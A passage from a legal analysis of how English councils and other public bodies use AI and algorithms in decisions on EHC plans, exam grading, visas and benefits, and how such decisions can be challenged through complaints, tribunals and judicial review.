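Putting provision in the wrong section of a plan also has legal effects. Under the regulations, special educational provision belongs in section F, which the council must secure, and health care provision belongs in section G, which the local NHS body must arrange. The Act treats therapy that educates or trains a child as educational, so speech therapy usually belongs in section F. If an assistant puts it in section G because a hospital therapist recommended it, the duty would move from the council to the NHS. If the assistant puts it in section A, among the family's wishes, nobody would have to provide the therapy.

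Conflicting advice is harder, because the draft may contain no identifiable mistake. In Imosphere's illustration, one report says a child can work independently for about 20 minutes, and another says he needs continuous adult prompting. A general-purpose model might write that he "can work independently with appropriate adult support", which hides the need to decide which professional was right. Imosphere has an interest in making rival products look careless, and it offers this as an example of what could happen, without saying how often it does.

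Parents have some chance to catch such mistakes. The council must attach the original advice to the plan as section K and give the family at least 15 days to comment on a draft. But parents would have to compare every line of the plan with perhaps ten reports. The caseworker is paid to make that comparison and has the authority to correct the plan.

### How councils use AI to draft plans

Councils have a strong reason to want help. Imosphere, citing government statistics from June 2026, says that England had 718,800 plans and that councils issued fewer than half of new ones within 20 weeks.

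The idea of using AI to help produce education, health and care (EHC) plans predates today's language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans* (Hirschmann and de Coverley, 2025) describes a government-funded project in Ealing, Staffordshire and Suffolk in 2018 and 2019, which estimated that AI could save about 25% of the cost or time of producing plans. More recent claims are much larger. Agilisys (2025), a supplier, advertised an average time saving of 80% per plan, and the Local Government Association's *Barking and Dagenham Council* reports that the council's own app cut drafting time from four or five hours to less than five minutes.

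These figures need care. Agilisys also reported more than 1,000 hours saved and more than 500 children supported, or roughly two hours per child. It quoted a manager who used to write one plan a day and could now write two or three, a saving of between a half and two-thirds. A draft produced in five minutes still has to be checked. If a child's file contains ten 12-page reports with 400 words on a page, a caseworker reading 240 words a minute needs 200 minutes to read them. If she used to spend four and a half hours on a plan, she now spends nearly three and a half, including the five minutes for the draft, and saves about 24%. She might save more if the software links each sentence to its source. But a council that saves 80% should be able to explain how its staff still check the drafts against the evidence.

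Agilisys (2026) says that 25 authorities used its tool 6,939 times between September 2025 and July 2026, and that a user checked, refined and approved every draft. It counts each use as a different child, although a caseworker could run the tool twice on the same child's file.

Stoke-on-Trent was among the first councils to describe its process publicly. BBC's *AI speeding up special educational needs reports* explains that the tool extracts information from professional reports and writes it into a plan, and that a caseworker who knows the children then checks each report for misunderstandings. The council issued 43% of its plans on time in 2023-24 and, provisionally, 83% in April 2025. AI may account for only part of the improvement, since the council had also recruited psychologists, changed how it processed applications and intervened earlier to reduce demand.

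Somerset promised in *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes* that its assistant "will never be used to dictate the level of Educational Provision". In a later notice, *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool*, Somerset says that it has tested the assistant extensively and that officers review, edit and approve every draft. Children and Families Newcastle's *The Role of AI in the EHCP Process* limits AI to tasks such as structuring documents and summarising information, and makes the caseworker responsible for everything in the plan. A Plymouth manager, quoted in the local radio report *Jobs will not be cut*, said that AI could do 80% of a first draft but would not replace the judgement about whether a child needs a plan.

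All four councils leave the formal decision to people, as the law requires. Their descriptions are less reassuring about the content of the plan. If an assistant leaves out one of a therapist's recommendations and the officer doesn't restore it, the assistant has affected the level of provision, even if the council didn't intend it to.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for AI-drafted plans, so we cannot say whether they are better or worse than those officers write alone. Officers' own plans are often poor. Schools Week's *How EHCPs fail our most vulnerable kids* (2025) reported that one group of schools had received plans copied from other children's, some with the wrong name, and that expert analysis suggested most plans broke the law by not making support specific and quantified. A well-designed assistant could help by flagging every provision that doesn't state a number of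 hours, but one built to imitate a council's past plans could just as easily repeat their faults.

In *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans*, Kenney reports that government-backed guidance allows schools to use AI for first drafts of their own support plans. Under the guidance, schools should not let AI decide whether a pupil has special educational needs, or write their contributions to EHC plans without "significant professional review". The Department for Education seems to have issued no equivalent guidance for councils, which write EHC plans and have the duty to deliver them.

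Parents' groups have been cautious. According to Hirschmann and de Coverley, the Somerset Parent Carer Forum was concerned about how the council would share sensitive data but was willing to see how well the trial worked. Writing for a parents' news site, Keer (2026) warns in *The AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that will dictate local SEND provision* of "huge hidden risks" in using AI for councils' plans to carry out the reforms, which affect many children at once.

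Hirschmann and de Coverley, both barristers, support carefully introduced tools that free staff to spend time with families. But they think someone will inevitably challenge a council for using AI to produce plans without adequate human oversight, and they say that officers might fetter their discretion or fail to consider important evidence.

### Letters about reviews that never happened

Even without AI, a council's paperwork can differ greatly from what it did, as a case in Stockton-on-Tees shows. Councils must review each EHC plan every year. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Council wrote to 99 families about EHC Plan reviews* describes a teenager who had been out of school for a long time and had missed a significant amount of support. For two years, the council sent the teenager's mother letters saying it had carried out the annual review when it had not. One letter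 dated the review to a Saturday and claimed that the council had consulted the teenager's school at a time when the teenager was not in school.

During the investigation, the council admitted sending letters like these to 99 other families. It said it had sent them to comply with its statutory duties. The Ombudsman, who called the letters "mendacious", replied that the council's duty was to carry out the reviews. The council agreed to pay £5,900, apologise, and write to the other families to consider whether their children's plans needed an early review.

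Nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that software wrote Stockton's letters, but an AI assistant would have made them easier to produce. It could also have avoided the errors that exposed them, by choosing a weekday and describing a plausible discussion with the right school. Stoke-on-Trent City Council's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance SEND Services in Stoke-on-Trent* (2025) says that the council may extend AI to annual reviews if its pilot succeeds. A sensible control would stop the software from producing a review letter until an officer has entered who attended the meeting and attached their notes.

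### Only the head teacher can exclude a pupil

A council can choose which of its officers decides about EHC plans, but section 51A of the Education Act 2002 gives the head teacher of a maintained school in England the power to exclude a pupil. Government guidance says that only the head teacher or an acting head may use this power.

Suppose a behaviour-tracking tool adds up a boy's penalty points, recommends permanent exclusion when he reaches 100 and drafts the letter. The head is at a conference, so her deputy reads the file carefully, agrees and sends the letter with the head's electronic signature. The exclusion is unlawful even though a person made the decision, because Parliament gave that decision to the head. If the deputy had worked for a council, the first question would have been whether its scheme of delegation covered him.

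The head cannot simply adopt the points total when she returns, either. Under the guidance, she may permanently exclude a pupil only for a serious breach or persistent breaches of the behaviour policy, and only if letting him stay would seriously harm the education or welfare of the pupil or others. The points are some evidence of the breaches, but they don't measure how much harm his staying would do. An assistant could properly put two years of incidents in date order, as long as the head checks whether it has left out the bullying that came before them.

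### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020, the government cancelled A-level and GCSE exams because of the pandemic. The Education Secretary directed Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to keep the distribution of grades as far as possible similar to that of previous years. Teachers sent the exam boards a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual did not simply accept the teachers' grades, because they were generous. They would have put about 38% of A-level entries at grade A or above, compared with about 25% in 2019. For larger classes, it used an algorithm that relied on the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades. The algorithm first worked out what share of a school's entries in a subject should receive each grade:

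share = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's entries that had earned the grade in recent years, usually 2017 to 2019. The algorithm used pupils' earlier exam results to predict the share of the 2020 class that should earn the grade (q) and the share of the previous classes that should have earned it (p). r is the proportion of the 2020 class whose earlier results were available.

Suppose 10% of a school's biology entries had received an A* in previous years. Pupils' earlier results predicted 8% for those entries and 12% for the class of 2020, and were available for three-quarters of the 2020 class. The class's A* share would be 10 + 0.75 × (12 − 8), or 13%. After further adjustments, the top 13% in the teachers' ranking would receive an A*. A pupil's own earlier results affected her grade only by changing the prediction for the whole class. If nobody at her school had earned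 an A* in biology for three years, and her class looked no stronger than the earlier ones, she could not get one, however good her work was.

The algorithm could not work reliably with very small classes. Pupils in classes of about five or fewer received their teachers' grades, and those in classes of up to about 15 received grades based on both their teachers' grades and the algorithm. Private schools had more small classes, so their pupils benefited more often.

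Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades in England (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three) and raised 2.2%. Two days later, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same evening.

Lawyers were already preparing claims. The campaign group Foxglove acted for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in London, and the Good Law Project supported other students. One argument was that Ofqual had exceeded its powers, because the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 requires it to promote qualifications that reliably indicate a person's knowledge, skills and understanding. The students said these grades reflected the school's record. Ofqual could have answered that the same Act also requires consistent standards over time, which the teachers' grades would not have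 delivered.

The students' lawyers also relied on the data-protection rule about solely automated decisions, which was stricter then. Ofqual maintained that its process was not solely automated, because teachers and exam board staff took part. That answer would look weak under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, because the teachers supplied data before the algorithm ran and nobody reviewed each pupil's result before the boards issued it. Other complaints were that the process was irrational and discriminatory, and that pupils had no proper way to appeal.

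On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Hirschmann and de Coverley describe the litigation, in which de Coverley was involved, as successful, and the students got the outcome they wanted. But no court ruled on their arguments, so the litigation set no precedent.

A non-delegation argument might not have helped the students much, because people at Ofqual had chosen every part of the formula, as the HMRC officers in *Rogers and Shaw* had chosen their criteria. Ofqual had also published the formula, so the students were better informed than the Houston teachers or the Italian teachers whose postings nobody could explain. The unfairness was closer to fettering, because nobody could raise the grade of an outstanding pupil at a school with modest results. But a court might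 have doubted whether an exam board exercises a statutory discretion when it awards a grade.

An AI assistant for EHC plans could have an effect similar to that of Ofqual's formula, even though it would contain no such formula. If it learned from past decisions that one school's requests usually fail, it might recommend refusing that school's next request for reasons unrelated to the child.

### An assistant recommends refusing to assess Leo

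Leo Marsh, an invented pupil, is nine and autistic. He reads and does maths as well as most children his age. His school pays a teaching assistant to sit with him for 18 hours a week, but he still runs out of class most days, and he has missed 31 of the last 120 school days. His mother asks the council for an EHC needs assessment. The council's AI assistant produces this draft:

> Leo's attainment in reading and mathematics is average for his age. He does not have special educational needs that require an EHC plan. Recommendation: refuse to assess.

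An officer with delegated authority has 30 requests to deal with that day. She reads the draft, finds it clear and approves it.

Under section 36, the question is whether Leo has or may have special educational needs and whether a plan may be necessary. The assistant's draft instead states that he does not need a plan, which is a question for the end of an assessment. Average attainment would not settle even that question. The SEND Code warns against assuming that a child whose attainment is normal for his age has no learning difficulty or disability. To correct the error, the officer should answer each part of the statutory test in her own words, and the council should rewrite the template to use "may" where the Act does.

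The system prompt contains an instruction to recommend refusal unless a child is at least two years behind. Under the Code, councils may use criteria as guidelines, but must be willing to depart from them and must not apply a blanket policy to certain types of need. An officer who treats the instruction as decisive fetters her discretion. If the council wants to keep the two-year gap as one indicator among several, it should publish that indicator and tell both the assistant and its officers that a child who is less than two years behind can still need an assessment.

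The draft also leaves out the 18 hours of support and the missed days. Under the Code, councils should consider whether a child has progressed only because of much more help than schools usually give, so Leo's average marks may be evidence of how much support he needs. The school sent its support timetable as a scan, which the assistant could not read. The officer has therefore missed something relevant, and arguably failed to take reasonable steps to inform herself. She needs to phone the school, and the software should list every attachment it has not read.

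Nobody spoke to Leo's mother after she sent in the form. Section 36(4) requires the council to consult her before it decides, and the regulations require it to do so as soon as practicable after it receives the request. Before looking at any recommendation, the officer should ask Leo's mother what happens at home and record her answer. The officer may learn that Leo copes at school until three o'clock and then cannot speak for an hour.

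The officer had authority to decide, but she formed no view of her own, so in substance the assistant made the decision. Another officer should reconsider the request, or she should do so herself with enough time to read it.

The council has a wider problem under the Equality Act. A rule based on attainment is likely to disadvantage disabled children who keep up academically, and the council never checked whether it does. To find out, it could ask experienced officers to decide 100 past requests from children with average marks, half of whom are autistic, without seeing the assistant's recommendations. If the assistant recommended refusal for many children whom the officers would have assessed, the council should stop using it for this purpose until it has been corrected.

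Section 36(5) entitles Leo's mother to reasons for a refusal. The letter tells her that his marks are average, which she already knew, and does not deal with his attendance or his support. Under *Ermakov*, the council cannot normally cure this by supplying new reasons afterwards.

When the officer starts again, she writes that Leo is autistic, that he may need more help than his school can provide from its own resources, and that an assessment should establish how much. The council agrees to assess him. A refusal could also have been lawful if, for instance, the support had been two hours a week, Leo had rarely missed school, and his mother and teachers agreed that he was settled there.

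Correcting Leo's case does not help the other children whose requests went through the same prompt. If the assistant has recommended 120 refusals since September, an officer should review all of them, starting with the children whose marks were average.

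## How such decisions are challenged and what the courts can order

Leo Marsh's mother and Joan Pask could both ask their councils to reconsider, and both could complain to the Ombudsman. Only Leo's mother could appeal to a tribunal. Either could apply for judicial review, but a court normally expects people to use any suitable alternative first.

### Complaints and the Ombudsman

Under regulations and guidance, a council should deal with a social care complaint quickly, normally in a single stage. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Camden (24 018 819)* lists what the reply should contain, including how the council considered the complaint, what it concluded and how to take the complaint to the Ombudsman. A complaint is the cheapest way to get a person to look at the case properly, but it may fail if the reviewer relies on a new AI summary of the same file.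 Local Government Lawyer reports that around 40 schools already use a platform that helps manage complaints and draft replies. Joan should ask who reviewed her case and whether that person listened to the recording.

The Ombudsman's service is free. The Ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot force a council to provide it, as the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Investigation into complaints about Buckinghamshire Council* (2026) explains. The Ombudsman also cannot question the outcome if the council reached it without fault. This limit need not block Joan's complaint, which is that her social worker approved a draft that misapplied the legal test.

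Many complaints end at the initial check. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman usually turns away complaints about events more than 12 months old unless there is a good reason for the delay. Someone who discovers two years later that an AI assistant wrote her assessment would have to argue that she could not have known sooner. The Ombudsman also closed a complaint about a care assessment in July because further investigation would not have changed the outcome (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, 2026).

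### Why a tribunal may never mention the AI

Parents can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal if a council refuses to assess a child or to make an EHC plan, and they can challenge much of what a plan contains. The tribunal decides the question afresh on the evidence before it. In a Leeds case, the council assessed a child but refused to make a plan, and the tribunal ordered it to make one in early 2023. The mother then complained to the Ombudsman about support the child had missed during a later appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council criticised by Ombudsman for failing to ensure child received SEN provision*.

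Leo's mother would probably win her appeal by proving that he has 18 hours of support a week and has missed 31 days of school. The tribunal would not need to ask who wrote the refusal, and Leo would benefit sooner than he would from an argument about delegation. But the council could keep using the prompt that produced the refusal, and a First-tier Tribunal decision does not bind anyone in later cases. The Ombudsman cannot normally investigate a decision that a parent has appealed, so quite possibly nobody would ever examine how the council used the assistant.

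Adults have no equivalent appeal against most care decisions, although section 72 of the Care Act lets ministers create one. Joan can get a binding ruling only through judicial review.

### Three months to start a claim

A claimant must apply for judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds first arose. A complaint does not extend this deadline. If the council refuses Joan on 5 January and answers her complaint on 20 March, she has about two weeks left to find a lawyer, write to the council and start a claim. She also needs the court's permission to proceed, so she must show that she has an arguable case.

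Sales thinks courts should be more willing to extend the time limit for challenges to automated systems' decisions, because outsiders may find it very difficult to collect the evidence in time. He said this in a lecture, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on getting an extension.

### Finding out what the council used

The government's transparency register is the easiest place to start, though few councils publish records there. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's entry for its own chatbot, *LGSCO Chatbot*, names the supplier, the team that runs it and the manager responsible. An entry like this gives Joan someone to write to, but it does not show whether an official used the tool on her case. To find out, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the transcript and the assistant's first draft if the council kept them.

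Data protection impact assessments contain more about the tool itself. An organisation must carry one out before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, and the assessment must describe the processing, the risks to people and the measures that will reduce them. The organisation does not have to publish it, so people who want to read one usually request it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

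In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, made such a request to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its assessments of any profiling, machine learning or AI in the service that looks for benefit fraud. The DWP refused, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters, but released redacted copies in February 2023. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed Mr Hurfurt's appeal for fuller disclosure in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), almost four years after his request, because criminals could use the withheld material to piece together the DWP's methods.

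The tribunal still criticised the five assessments. It thought that the DWP had used them as general risk assessments, included much that did not belong in them, and failed to separate risks to people's data from risks to its own systems. It also found the DWP's published privacy information inadequate, which strengthened the case for disclosure. Mr Hurfurt lost, but his appeal led the DWP to release further material during the hearing, including its scores for various risks.

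Two features of the ruling should worry future claimants. Because the DWP had mixed different kinds of information, the tribunal thought it unrealistic to separate them, so a badly written assessment may be easier to keep secret than a good one. The tribunal also gave less weight to the public interest in understanding AI because staff examined every case that the software flagged, though its open judgment does not discuss how carefully they did so. The ruling sets no precedent, but the DWP is likely to argue again that staff check the cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review and says staff will make all the decisions.

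A public body can also refuse a request that would take too long to answer. A Mr Lotz asked the DWP how it chose the order in which people had to move to universal credit. The DWP said it had given him everything it held, and the Information Commissioner accepted this. Detailed questions from the tribunal then revealed that three DWP teams held relevant material, including the code that produced the lists. In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal formally allowed his appeal but ordered no disclosure, because a central government department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours' work. The DWP had already spent about 26 hours and estimated that extracting the code would take another 70. The limit for a council is 18 hours, so a claimant should ask for one identifiable document, such as the system prompt in force on the day of the decision.

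Once a claim begins, the duty of candour should produce more information than any of these requests. The public body must disclose even facts and reasoning that damage its case, and may have to pay costs if it doesn't. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty applies before a claim starts. Sales would prefer it to apply then in cases about automated systems, because a claimant may need to know how the system works to show that she has an arguable case. Lewin and Clapp expect public lawyers to face an "AI duty of candour", and suggest that public bodies publish a statement of which AI products they use, when and why.

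Suppose Joan's lawyer asks who made the decision, and the council replies that a qualified social worker did. If the council leaves out that an AI assistant proposed the finding and the social worker corrected only a name, it has not fully explained the facts. The lawyer should still ask about the assistant directly, and request the first draft, the prompt and the log of when the social worker opened each document.

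### Proving what went wrong

The court will not usually order a public body to hand over documents that might contradict its evidence unless there is some sign that the evidence is inaccurate. This is a problem for a claimant who suspects a fault in a supplier's model. Sales accepts that the claimant may need to see the code. He suggests that if the code is commercially sensitive, the court could allow only named lawyers and experts to read it, as courts do in competition cases.

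Someone then has to explain the code to the judge. In judicial review, courts admit expert evidence only when they need it, but they have suggested that a serious technical error in the decision-maker's reasoning can justify admitting it. Sales thinks courts should often admit it in challenges to automated systems. He expects they may have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts, which is rare in judicial review and would be expensive.

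He also asks whether a claimant must prove that the whole system is flawed, since one central logic produces every result. The answer should depend on what she wants from the court. Joan can win by showing that her own assessment applied the wrong test and that nobody with authority corrected it, without knowing how often this happens to other people. A campaign group that wants the council to stop using the assistant altogether has a harder task. Under *R (A)*, the Supreme Court's 2021 case on policies, the group would have to show that the policy could not operate lawfully, or that a material and identifiable number of cases were bound to go wrong. A prompt telling the assistant to count relatives' help against everyone might meet that test. A model that makes unpredictable mistakes in 3% of cases probably would not, and the Supreme Court did not want judges doing statistical exercises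 to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Such a group has an easier argument under *Bridges*, where the claimant won without having to prove that the police's software was biased. Sales suggests that, where there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could also require the public body to explain how its system works and what results it produces, and could draw adverse conclusions if it offers no witness who can. This seems fair, because only the public body and its supplier have the information.

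### What the court can order

A court that finds a decision unlawful will most often quash it, so the decision has no legal effect and the council must decide again. Joan would get a proper assessment, but the council could still refuse her a care package if it did so lawfully. The court can also make a declaration, which is a formal statement of the legal position, or order a public body to do or stop doing something. It does not award damages merely because a decision was unlawful.

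Quashing one decision may cast doubt on thousands of others made with the same tool. Judges have said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos results, but Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy expecting chaos. He thinks courts may need to devise orders that do justice to the claimant without forcing a public body to scrap an expensive system that generally works. Since 2022, section 29A of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has let a court delay when a quashing order takes effect or limit its effect on the past. A judge could use it to give a council three months to correct a prompt, but people the council had wrongly refused would have to wait.

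### When the outcome would have been the same

Section 31(2A) of the 1981 Act requires the court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court may disregard this requirement for reasons of exceptional public interest. A council could argue that a human would have reached the same answer as its AI assistant because that answer was right.

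The argument works well for a fixed rule. If only people with savings below a stated sum qualify and the claimant has twice that much, it makes no difference that the wrong person or a machine refused her. For a value judgement, the court has to predict what an official would have decided after considering the case properly, and reasonable officials may disagree. If six out of ten experienced social workers would have refused Joan and four would have accepted her, a refusal was likely but not highly likely. In *Plan B Earth* (2020), a case about expanding Heathrow Airport, the Court of Appeal warned judges applying this test against judging the merits of the decision, and said they would often find it difficult or impossible to be sure enough of the outcome. The airport company later won an appeal to the Supreme Court on other grounds.

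If the council ran the assistant 20 more times and got 20 refusals, that would show only that the assistant is consistent. A statement from the social worker that she would have refused anyway is more relevant, but notes made before she saw the draft would be much better evidence. The council could also succeed if the claimant had evidence of difficulty with at most one of the outcomes in the Care Act regulations, because no decision in the claimant's favour would then have been lawful.

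This point is stronger when the delegation was unlawful, because the claimant's complaint is that nobody with authority ever judged her case. Section 31(2A) contains no exception for this. But if a court refused a remedy because it agreed with the software's output, the council, which Parliament chose to make the decision, would never have judged her case. A court should therefore be reluctant to refuse a remedy under the section unless only one answer was open to the council.

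### The Home Office's visa-sorting tool

Most disputes about government software end before a judge rules on them. Two ended this way in August 2020. The first was a claim by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants about a Home Office tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green, and the second was the dispute over that year's exam grades.

Caseworkers had to look harder at applications rated red and justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020).

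Nationality was one factor in the ratings, and people of certain nationalities automatically received a red rating. Refusals also counted as "adverse events" that could keep a nationality on the suspect list, so past refusals helped to cause new ones. The claimants argued that the tool was discriminatory and irrational, and that it influenced decisions although the Home Office was authorised to use it only to decide how much scrutiny to apply. The success rates alone could not prove that the tool influenced decisions, because red applications may already have been weaker. But in 2017 the official inspector of borders and immigration had called it a "de facto decision-making tool".

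On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using its visa algorithm and redesign the process. It would consider the points about unconscious bias and nationality, and leave nationality out in the meantime. The letter denied that the tool was discriminatory and said the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary accepted the allegations, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, by the claimants' lawyers, calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The claimants got the tool withdrawn, but they did not get the court declaration of unlawfulness they had also sought.

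Both sides can have good reasons to stop at this point. The public body avoids the precedent and disclosure that a hearing would bring, and the claimant avoids the risk of losing. A council can likewise avoid a hearing in a single case by offering a fresh assessment. Once Joan has accepted one, a court will rarely hear her claim, because there is nothing left to put right.

### What Australia conceded over Robodebt

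Robodebt ended with much fuller admissions. The system was a fixed-rule program that took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. If a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, the program would calculate her income as A$500 in every fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden income while she was out of work. Unless she could disprove this, often with payslips that were years old, she would be given a debt to repay.

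Deanna Amato found out about her debt of A$2,754 when the government took her tax refund. Its letters had gone to an old address. After she sued, officials checked with her former employer and bank, and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) records that the government conceded it had acted unlawfully in basing the debt on averaged income, adding a 10% penalty and seizing the refund. The Federal Court made orders by consent on 27 November 2019, about a week before the hearing was due.

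Katherine Prygodicz and five others brought a class action for about 648,000 people. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaged income. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts those debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had already promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected. Justice Murphy, who called the affair "a massive failure of public administration", approved a settlement in which the government agreed to pay another A$112 million and accept declarations that such debts were invalid. The government did not admit that it was liable to pay compensation.

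By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 individual cases. The government neither appealed nor changed the system, which ran until November 2019. A claimant could overturn her own debt while the system kept producing debts for other people. The same could happen if parents won EHC appeals one at a time against a council using a faulty prompt.

The matter continued after the 2021 settlement because a royal commission uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and the first payments were due from October.

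The government's concession in Ms Amato's case was more useful to other people than the Home Office's. Her lawyers could tell anyone with a similar debt that the government had accepted it was unlawful, whereas the Home Office's letter left the next claimant to prove everything again. A claimant in England who is offered a settlement can ask for an agreed declaration as well as a fresh decision, but the court must be satisfied that it is right to make the declaration.
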